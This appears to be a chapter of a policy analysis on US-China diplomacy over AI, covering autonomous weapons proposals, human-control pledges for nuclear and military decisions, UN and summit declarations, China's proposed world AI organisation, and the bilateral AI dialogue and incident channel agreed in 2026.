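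China gave more detail seven months later, in a working paper for the same treaty's talks on lethal autonomous weapons. China (2022) proposed to divide these weapons into unacceptable ones, which countries should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It wanted a legal ban on weapons with all five of these characteristics:

1. The weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
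2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of the conditions or the target.
5. It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Hardly any weapon would meet this definition. A swarm of drones that chose people in a city to kill without human approval would escape the ban if an officer could call it back, because it would lack the third characteristic. An engineer could exempt almost any weapon by adding an off switch. Few generals would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that might attack their own troops, so China was offering to give up something it probably had no use for.

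Under China's criteria, a drone swarm would be acceptable only if it always stayed under human control and obeyed the laws of war, for instance by distinguishing soldiers from civilians. But China also wanted each country to choose its own measures for these weapons, which would leave China to judge its own drones.

China defended the narrow definition by arguing that a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defences. It pointed out that a highly autonomous drone may only be taking photographs. That is a fair objection to banning all autonomous systems, but it doesn't explain why a ban on lethal ones should cover only those that can't be switched off.

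### The American declaration and the military AI summits

The American text was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it promise to use military AI lawfully, hold people accountable for it and keep it under human oversight. Camp and Bachman count 55 countries that have endorsed it. China declined to sign in November 2023, the same month Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks.

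The Chinese delegation gave no detailed reason, saying only that major powers "should adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" towards such technologies. Camp and Bachman suggest that China may have been reluctant to limit its military options. This is possible, but the declaration's main principles were close to what China had asked of all countries in 2021. China had also called for universal rules based on broad consensus, so it may equally have disliked joining a text sponsored by Washington.

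Whatever its reason, China declined to endorse a specific text that it could have endorsed without getting or giving up any chips. Any list of refusals in this field has to include this one, although a government can reject a document and still be willing to discuss its subject.

The two countries also attended a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which began in The Hague in February 2023. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action" with no legal force, but China did not. The source is a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, which describes both summits in one sentence although they produced separate texts. It is therefore decent evidence about Seoul but poor evidence about what China did in The Hague.

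Neither China nor the United States signed at the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present accepted the summit's 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Countries would also share information about how they oversee such weapons, where national security allowed.

These principles weren't binding, but Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates also blamed bad relations between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each government fears that restraint will put it at a disadvantage against its adversaries.

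In a little over two years, Washington went from sponsoring a text of this kind to declining one. This change in policy weakens any claim that the United States has consistently led on military AI. The United States was not rejecting a Chinese proposal, though, since China stayed out as well.

### How AI could enter nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, computers and communications that a government uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. AI could help at each stage. A program might examine satellite data for signs of a missile launch, estimate what the enemy intends, or rank possible responses for a president who has only minutes to choose. At the extreme, a government could let a program launch missiles by itself.

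The earlier ones could be dangerous too, though many people would find only the last of these frightening. Suppose a warning program reports with 97 percent confidence that forty missiles are on their way, and a second program recommends launching before they land. The president has ten minutes and no independent way to check, so he gives the order. Then it turns out that the first program had misread the satellite data. A human made the decision, but he relied on machines for both the evidence and the advice.

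### From the American request to Lima

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022, in a joint document for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In early May 2024, according to Camp and Bachman, American officials publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise. They hoped China's agreement could be an early result of the Geneva talks that month. Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) mentioned the request in its preview of the meeting.

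China did not agree in Geneva. Neither government's readout mentioned such a pledge or explained why China withheld it. Beijing may not have decided yet, or it may have wanted to save an easy agreement for the two presidents.

Six months later, at their last meeting as presidents, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman call this a "significant breakthrough" and the biggest advance from the two countries' AI talks.

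The nuclear pledge is also the best example of an American AI proposal that China accepted. Washington had asked for one specific promise, and there is no sign that it eased its chip controls to get it. In September 2024, an observer might have counted the pledge as a Chinese refusal, but China agreed to it two months later. Critics of Washington could make the same mistake if they count Chinese proposals as refused after only a few months without an answer.

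The promise is narrow. The two leaders spoke only about the decision to use nuclear weapons, although Camp and Bachman at one point describe the promise as an agreement to limit the use of AI in nuclear command and control. The table shows that this decision is only a small part of command and control.

| Stage | What AI might do | Does the Lima statement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Judge whether a satellite has detected a missile launch | No |
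| Decision support | Estimate the enemy's intentions and recommend a response | No |
| Decision | Choose to use nuclear weapons | Yes, a human must control this |
| Transmission | Pass the order to submarines and missile crews | Not explicitly |

Biden and Xi did not define human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The term covers a president who studies the evidence himself, but arguably also one who approves whatever an AI system recommends. They did not set up inspections or an exchange of information about the systems each side uses. Russia, which Washington had also asked to commit to human control, was not involved, and Sun Chenghao's plan to bring in the remaining nuclear powers is still only a scholar's suggestion.

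Inspections would be difficult even if China and the United States both wanted them. Satellite images can show missile silos, but not whether a program or an officer wrote the warning on a commander's screen. To check that, each country's inspectors would need access to some of the other's most secret computers.

Even so, the central promise is fairly believable, because neither Xi nor an American president has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war without him. For the same reason, it probably changed little about how either country runs its arsenal. A promise about early warning would be more demanding, since a military might gain valuable minutes by trusting a program.

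Camp and Bachman wanted the two governments to follow the Lima meeting with an official dialogue on military AI. The subject next came up at the highest level two years later, and the Treasury Secretary announced the result for the American side.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he first described it as an understanding that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

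The first rule would require a person to be involved when a drone decides whether to fire at a truck, while the second would let a general approve an offensive at dawn and leave the drones to choose their own targets until nightfall. Bessent's fuller remarks are closer to the second, since he also said that AI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions", though he didn't say what made an action major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

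VOA reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. According to the Chinese account, which Xinhua published and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always stays under human control. That does not necessarily refer to military use. Trump was vaguer still, saying that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

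The leaders could have put the understanding in writing. That same Thursday, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. They may have left military AI out because Putin objected, because Beijing didn't want it in writing, or because Trump and Xi had discussed it too briefly to agree on a text. No public account establishes the reason. It is also not publicly known whether Trump or Xi raised the subject, so the understanding can't be counted as a Chinese offer or an American one.

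What Bessent described, if his account is accurate, still goes further than Lima because it covers conventional forces, where militaries have much stronger reasons to automate. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody clearly defines which decisions must stay with humans.

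### What an unwritten promise is worth

A spoken promise can have some effect. An American or Chinese officer who thinks a new system leaves too little to human judgement can now point out that his own president promised otherwise. The promise may also weaken the argument that one side must automate because the other is doing so, but only among people who believe it. Diplomats could build on it by drawing up a short list of decisions that always need a named officer's approval, such as firing on a crewed ship, striking the other country's territory or attacking its early-warning satellites.

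Without a text, however, neither government can show that the other has broken its word. If Chinese drones sank a Philippine patrol boat and Washington accused Beijing of letting the drones choose the target, Beijing could answer that this wasn't a major operation, or that an officer was involved because he had switched the drones on. Bessent's two versions would support different verdicts. The Americans would also struggle to prove what the drones' software had done, and a later president could say that he had never agreed to anything.

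The Shenzhen understanding is weaker than Lima in this respect. Lima's nuclear promise is at least on record, and both leaders had a strong interest in keeping it. Shenzhen's promise about conventional forces requires commanders to give up speed in a war, when they would most want it, and trust that the enemy is doing the same. Liao expects deadly AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and he wants experts to work out beforehand how such an error could start or escalate a war.

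### The memorandum on military crises

After an error of that kind, the two militaries would need to talk quickly, and their record on this is bad. A call about the balloon went unanswered in 2023. Beijing suspended the military hotline in August 2022 and agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but the two sides rarely used it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence chiefs agreed in October 2025 to set up military channels.

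Another attempt followed Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed they would speed up this work. Defence officials then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The two sides were still negotiating in mid-November, a few days before the Shenzhen summit.

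This may be the critics' strongest case in the military field. Two Russian outlets summarised a South China Morning Post report on the delay. Kommersant's *SCMP* reports that China proposed the memorandum and is keen to have it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. Interfax's *КНР и США разрабатывают соглашение для предотвращения инцидентов между военными* is more cautious about where the idea came from. It reports that Chinese officials mentioned the memorandum first and that, according to one source, the two sides had discussed it during the September summit.

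Both summaries rest on anonymous sources and blame the delay on Washington. But American officials had agreed in principle to a memorandum and were arguing about its contents less than two months later. China took six months to make the nuclear pledge. It is too early to call the American delay a refusal, though it might become one if the argument in Washington goes on for another year.

None of these reports mentions AI in the draft, but the memorandum could still matter for AI. Kommersant cites experts who say the existing arrangements suit accidental collisions at sea or in the air but are inadequate for a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan. Suppose an American drone boat misreads a radar signal near Taiwan and fires on a Chinese destroyer. The Americans would want to tell the Chinese military within minutes that nobody had ordered the attack. They could try a military line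 or the new incident channel for AI, and it would help to have settled beforehand which one the Chinese would answer. They would also have to admit that a machine had opened fire without human involvement, which Trump promised would not happen, according to the broader of Bessent's two versions.

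## The United Nations, the AI summits and China's proposed world organisation

Unlike the memorandum on military crises, most of China's AI proposals were addressed to every country. Washington backed some of this diplomacy under Biden and has rejected most of it under Trump. Critics count these rejections as refusals to cooperate with China on safety. Whether they are right depends on how much the proposals had to do with safety, and on whether Washington was rejecting China, the United Nations or international rules for AI in general.

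### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within a week, China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General (China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The ambassador sent it for reference, so no reply was required.

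China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) includes some safety proposals that many American experts would support. China asks countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", and asks developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". But the initiative doesn't specify who would run the tests, which abilities they would look for or what should happen to a model that fails. It mentions "unpredictable risks" without naming human extinction or any other catastrophe.

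Beijing put its complaints about American policy in the same text. It opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. It presumably had export controls in mind, since the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules on 17 October, the day the forum opened. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' "social systems". An American official might agree about elections but suspect that Beijing also wanted to protect its censorship.

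Washington could hardly endorse the whole Initiative without condemning its own chip rules, but it could still agree with China about safety. Two weeks later, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain on 1 and 2 November 2023, the United States and China signed a declaration with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. This warning is plainer than anything in the Initiative. China's decision to sign is also some evidence against the view that it discusses safety only to get chips, since the declaration offered it none. But the declaration was not binding, so China gave up little by signing.

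### The two resolutions of 2024

In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on AI through the UN General Assembly, and each supported the other's. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. The American resolution, adopted in March, was titled "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development". The Chinese one, adopted in July, was titled "Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence". Both titles are given in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

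Capacity-building means helping poorer countries get the skills, computers and institutions they need to use AI. By backing the Chinese resolution, the Biden administration showed that it would support a Chinese text at the United Nations, but this did little for safety because the text was mainly about access. If Trump's officials rejected the same resolution today, a critic could fairly accuse them of refusing to help spread AI to poor countries, but it would be much harder to accuse them of refusing to make AI safer.

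### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

China's next major text was more detailed. The World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai with strong government backing, published the thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July 2025. The first nine points are mostly about developing AI and using it in fields from farming to public services, and the tenth is about safety.

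In that point, the drafters ask countries to "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI", share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. They also want more research into making models easier to understand. These requests are more useful than the 2023 text, because a government could do most of these things without agreeing with Beijing about anything else.

The plan's twelfth point probably comes closest to a request to Washington. It encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing ones, including by building platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments. If Brazil and China recognised each other's assessments, a Brazilian hospital could rely on a test done in Shanghai instead of repeating it. In March 2026, Zhou Bowen, who chairs the AI safety working group of China's main standards body for AI safety, called for exploring mutual recognition, according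 to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

The plan doesn't mention loss of control or catastrophic risk, although Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that experts at the same conference warned about both. Concordia AI reads the plan as strong support for international safety measures but doubts that much will come of it. The conference issued the plan, rather than the central government directly, and the plan names no body to carry it out, so an American official who wanted to accept it would have had no clear counterpart to contact.

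The White House had published its own AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, three days before the Chinese plan, so it was not a reply. In it, the administration complained that international bodies were promoting burdensome rules and that Chinese companies had influenced standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The Chinese plan supports the work of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that writes technical standards. The two governments were therefore already competing over who would write the world's AI standards, a dispute that has little to do with whether they could compare tests for dangerous models.

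### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the same conference, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). State media listed three goals for it: cooperating on innovation, narrowing the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and coordinating governance so that AI is beneficial. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited countries to help design it.

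Xi put the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. The United States belongs to APEC, and Xi had met Trump two days before, so he had a good opportunity to invite Washington directly, but no such invitation is publicly known. In June 2026 Beijing was still inviting "all parties" to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

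Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), as well as Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

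The most detailed account of WAICO's structure is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. It counts 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union, and China is the only member whose companies build frontier AI.

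A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state may join, and the Council can admit non-members as observers and set up working groups. Under the agreement, WAICO is supposed to help AI develop "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC lists three priorities for its work:

1. Building capacity through training, joint research and exchanges on policy.
2. Matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it.
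3. Supporting the United Nations, including its development goals and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

None of these priorities concerns extreme risk. Under the second, for example, WAICO might introduce a Tanzanian health ministry that needs software for reading X-rays to a Chinese company that sells it. This could do a great deal of good, but it would hardly affect the risk of someone losing control of a frontier model. SESEC also does not describe WAICO as having any power to inspect a laboratory or make a developer withdraw a dangerous model.

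WAICO could still become useful for safety. A summary by RCC, a regional communications body, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions, and the members could write standards for testing. SESEC doubts that members would take part as equals, since most have limited technical abilities. SESEC leaves open whether they would simply adopt Chinese standards.

Beijing's other announcements that week had a similar emphasis. On 17 July several government departments, led by the state planning agency, published a plan for international AI cooperation in eight areas. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists measures on data, computing power and open-source development first. The conference chair's statement gave more attention to safety. Xiao notes that it called for maintaining a safety "bottom line" and cooperating against the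 abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks.

### American answers

The table shows how the two governments responded to the main international texts and bodies on AI outside the military field.

| Date | Text or body | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley declaration | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on trustworthy AI | Led | Supported |
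| July 2024 | UN resolution on capacity-building | Supported | Led |
| February 2025 | Paris summit declaration | Refused to sign | Signed |
| September 2025 | UN Security Council debate | Rejected global governance | Backed multilateral oversight |
| February 2026 | UN scientific panel | Objected | Supported |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Signed | Signed |
| July 2026 | WAICO | Not a member | Founding member |

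The change came at the Paris summit, three weeks after Trump returned to office. Sixty-one countries and blocs signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused, according to China Focus. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain objected instead that the declaration was unclear about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. France and India chaired the summit, so Washington was not turning down a Chinese proposal. The summit is therefore good evidence that the new administration had lost interest in international safety work, but provides very little evidence about its attitude to China.

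In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China Focus writes that the two countries had swapped the roles they played two years earlier. That is true of the United States, but China had already supported an international AI institution within the UN framework in its 2023 Initiative.

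The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to check whether countries were obeying the treaty against biological weapons, and that he hoped the United Nations would help. This general appeal had about as little detail as most of the Chinese ones. It also proposed using AI to catch people making weapons, which is different from making AI itself safe.

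The next dispute was about the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly approved on 12 February 2026. The members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts". According to Concordia AI, the United States called the panel "a significant overreach" and said that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate". The panel's job is to assess evidence, so it can't dictate anything.

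Two of the panel's 40 members are Chinese. Song Haitao runs an AI institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and has argued for giving developing countries a larger role. Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud business and in 2024 signed a declaration urging countries to cooperate on AI safety risks. Concordia AI thinks both are more interested in applying AI and building capacity than in extreme risks. The panel was due to publish its first report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China had supported both the panel and the dialogue in its 2025 plan.

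At the AI summit in New Delhi, also in February 2026, the two governments endorsed the same declaration, which contained no binding commitments. Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI at the summit, but the United States was evidently still willing to sign a statement alongside China as long as the statement created no new authority over American companies.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration also launched its own international grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025. Its members, which do not include China, want secure supplies of what AI depends on, from critical minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea and Australia were among the first to join, and India joined during the New Delhi summit.

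Washington presents Pax Silica as protection against countries that might cut off vital supplies, and China is the obvious example because of its hold on critical minerals. To Beijing, Pax Silica looks much like the "exclusive groups" that the 2023 Initiative opposes. Xiao reports that some people in Washington interpret WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica, but Li Qiang proposed WAICO almost five months before Pax Silica existed. Beijing may still have hurried WAICO's launch because of Pax Silica.

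Neither grouping is mainly about safety. A country could join Pax Silica to get a reliable supply of chips and WAICO to train its engineers, and still have no better way to find out whether a model can help someone make a virus. American support for Pax Silica is therefore poor evidence that Washington has refused to work with China on safety, although it does show that the administration much prefers working with chosen partners to working with the United Nations.

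### Did Washington refuse to cooperate on safety?

On one reading, Washington rejected the only forum that includes everyone. At the launch of WAICO, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The World Internet Conference's 2025 report argues more practically that no country can contain AI's risks with its own rules when data and models cross borders easily. For instance, if a Chinese company released a dangerous open model, a criminal in a third country could download it and attack a hospital in a fourth. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might prevent the release, but the governments of the third and fourth countries would have had no say in the agreement and might get no warning.

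The scientific panel is the best evidence for this reading. China gained two of its 40 seats and no power over American companies, and the panel's work includes the risks that both governments say they care about, so the American objection is hard to explain as a defence against Chinese influence. In the statement that Concordia AI quotes, the United States complained about the UN's mandate, not about China. Kratsios's speech also supports this reading, because he rejected global governance in general, not a particular Chinese text.

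On the other reading, Washington rejected a forum in which Beijing would gain votes and standing while safety duties stayed vague. WAICO is the strongest evidence for this reading. Beijing chose the city, proposed the organisation and invited countries that mostly need technology, which China can supply. If the 37 members voted together at the United Nations or in a standards body, they could help China get its way on matters unrelated to safety. The United States would get no clear promise about testing or loss of control in return. The 2023 Initiative also supports this reading, because it combines modest requests about safety with an attack on export controls.

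The 2025 Action Plan lies somewhere in between. Its safety measures are sensible and it doesn't make them conditional on chips, but it assigns nobody to carry them out. Washington could have responded by naming an office for this work and asking Beijing to do the same. That would have been an easy way to find out whether the Chinese government meant what the conference had published.

The second reading explains less than its supporters may think. If WAICO's safety duties are vague, countries could propose clearer ones, and Ma Zhaoxu invited them to help design the organisation a year before it opened. Americans could reasonably have worried that joining would lend WAICO prestige and change nothing. But the Council can admit non-members as observers. Washington could ask to attend as an observer and propose a working group on models that help people make biological weapons. If the Council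 refused, sceptics would have much better evidence than they have now.

Washington can reject the United Nations as a place to govern AI and still work with China, as it did when it agreed to the incident channel in September 2026. A meeting of 193 governments is also a poor place for the two countries with the most advanced models to compare sensitive tests. The Trump administration also turned down texts that China hadn't written, in Paris and at the military AI summit in A Coruña, where China didn't sign either. The administration seems to object to international rules and UN authority much more than to talking with Beijing.

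The American record at the United Nations and the summits supports the charge that the United States has rejected global AI governance since 2025. It only weakly supports the charge that the United States has refused safety cooperation with China, because in most of its texts China asked little of anyone on safety, and in none did it ask anything of Washington in particular. Critics can still fairly complain about the panel, where the United States opposed shared scientific work on AI's risks although it had little to fear from China.

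Beijing could make its own forums more useful for safety by adopting proposals from experts it already works with. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, has a category for "catastrophic and existential risks", which it describes as mainly loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The experts, who include staff of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, don't treat these as the most pressing problems and say too little is known about what would trigger them. But they want countries to make their safety evaluations comparable, find ways to check that developers keep their promises, and report incidents to one another. Of the 24 countries they examined, fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

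Their report isn't a Chinese offer. But if China proposed the same measures in WAICO's Council, with a budget and a date for the first exchange of incident reports, Washington would find it much harder to say that the organisation is only about influence.

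## Talks under the second Trump administration

American and Chinese officials are not known to have held any talks on AI safety during the first sixteen months of Trump's second term. The two governments agreed to a dialogue in May 2026, discussed AI in September and agreed to set up the incident channel. The dispute is mostly about how to interpret Washington's silence in 2025 and its slowness in 2026. Critics can call the months without talks a refusal, while the administration can point to the later discussions and agreements as an acceptance.

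### Busan and the silence of 2025

The Geneva dialogue ended with Biden's presidency, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the dialogue was staffed. Seth Center, who had co-led the American delegation, held a State Department post that also ended in the transition. Chinese officials would have had no obvious American contact for arranging a second round in the spring of 2025.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term. Xi told Trump that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Xi didn't elaborate, and the American side never acknowledged discussing AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation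 against American chipmakers.

Xi's remark is better evidence for the critics than a speech at the United Nations would be, because he made it directly to the American president. But he named no topic, office or date. According to the newsletter, he might have been interested in continuing the Geneva dialogue, which is about as much as anyone could infer. American officials would have had to ask what he was proposing before they could accept. There is no public sign that anyone did, so Washington failed to follow up on the remark in Busan rather than rejecting an offer.

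In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences made a clearer request, telling the World Economic Forum in Davos that the official AI dialogue should resume. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* mentions his appeal. Zhao is a scholar, though, and couldn't make an offer on Beijing's behalf.

### What Mythos changed

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from public release. Sullivan had found the incoming Trump team uninterested in AI talks, but he told The Times that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". Officials told the newspaper that Mythos had alarmed both governments, and that quiet discussions were under way about reviving talks on an emergency channel. On 10 May, three days before Trump arrived in Beijing, a senior administration official told reporters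 that the White House wanted to create a communication channel on AI.

Mythos probably mattered because its danger was harder to dismiss as speculation than warnings about superhuman AI. A criminal with a copy could attack banks in both New York and Shanghai. Bessent, whose department oversees the American financial system, told CNBC the model was a "step function jump" and said he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months.

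Before it held any talks with China, the administration also partly abandoned its laissez-faire approach at home and began to restrict American models. According to the Center for American Progress, it applied export controls to the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

Relations were otherwise poor. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* notes that the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" technology theft and that Beijing had stopped Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI agent tool.

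### Beijing, May 2026

Bessent was the first to announce the talks, telling CNBC on 14 May, during the summit, that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. He later ranked the planned talks among the three most important achievements of the visit.

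Trump was much less definite. In a Fox News interview reproduced by Geopolitechs, he confirmed that he and Xi had discussed guardrails. He said it was "a little hard" to agree on any while the two countries were competing, but added a moment later, "we want to have some guardrails."

Beijing confirmed the agreement on 19 May, when Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, told reporters that the two presidents had held constructive discussions and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He didn't say what it would cover. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a wider agenda than Bessent's. Xie said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", and wanted a "race to the top" on safety.

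The White House's fact sheet from Beijing, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Iran, North Korea, soybeans, beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft, but not AI. Washington had agreed in Beijing to talks on AI but left them out of the fact sheet, perhaps because purchases of American goods made better publicity. The omission of AI from an American readout, as also happened after Busan, is therefore not proof that Washington had said no.

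### Waiting for the first meeting

Bessent thought the talks could start "within the next four to eight weeks", or by about the middle of July, but they didn't. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* relayed a Reuters report that the first AI dialogue under Trump would take place shortly before Xi's visit to the United States. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told Reuters that a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem. He expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

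Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on the weekend before the September summit, about four months after the announcement. Neither government has explained the delay. Beijing had never confirmed Bessent's timetable, and he may have been too optimistic. The summer's quarrel over distillation may also have made an early meeting awkward for both governments.

The meeting was in doubt almost until it happened. The Center for American Progress mentions a report that AI wouldn't be discussed at all. Around the start of September, China's state television published a post widely taken as a list of Chinese conditions. The broadcaster called for separating genuine security threats from technological competition, and wanted Washington to prove that any rules were "equally effective against its own companies" before asking China to restrict its models.

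The think tank answers that Washington had largely met this second condition. State attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Washington had also restricted American models more tightly than Chinese ones, since it exempted Chinese open models from the testing framework Trump ordered in June. But that framework is secret and formally voluntary, so Chinese officials couldn't easily check the claim.

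The Center for American Progress also quotes, apparently from the same post, a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. This is one of the most specific Chinese ideas of the year. Neither government has reported that a Chinese official put it to Bessent in New York, which would have made it an offer.

### Washington, September 2026

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that in New York, before the summit, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that Bessent concentrated on this in the talks. Xi and Trump approved the channel less than a week later. China had now accepted a second American proposal on AI, after the nuclear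 pledge in Lima, and this time it did so within days.

On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). He claimed that this was also China's position.

The Chinese readout gives a different impression. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump in the readout that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of the technology. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi, who urged safeguards, with Trump, who resisted curbs. The two did differ in tone, but Xi isn't known to have asked for any particular curb, so Trump may have been right that neither of them was proposing one.

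The two governments then published nearly identical texts about AI, which they had not done in Geneva or Beijing. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House used the same words with "SI" in place of "AI". China said the next exchange would take place "in" November, while the White House said "by" November. Since both wrote of the "next" exchange, they seem to have counted the New York talks as the first.

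The White House said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". In a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording".

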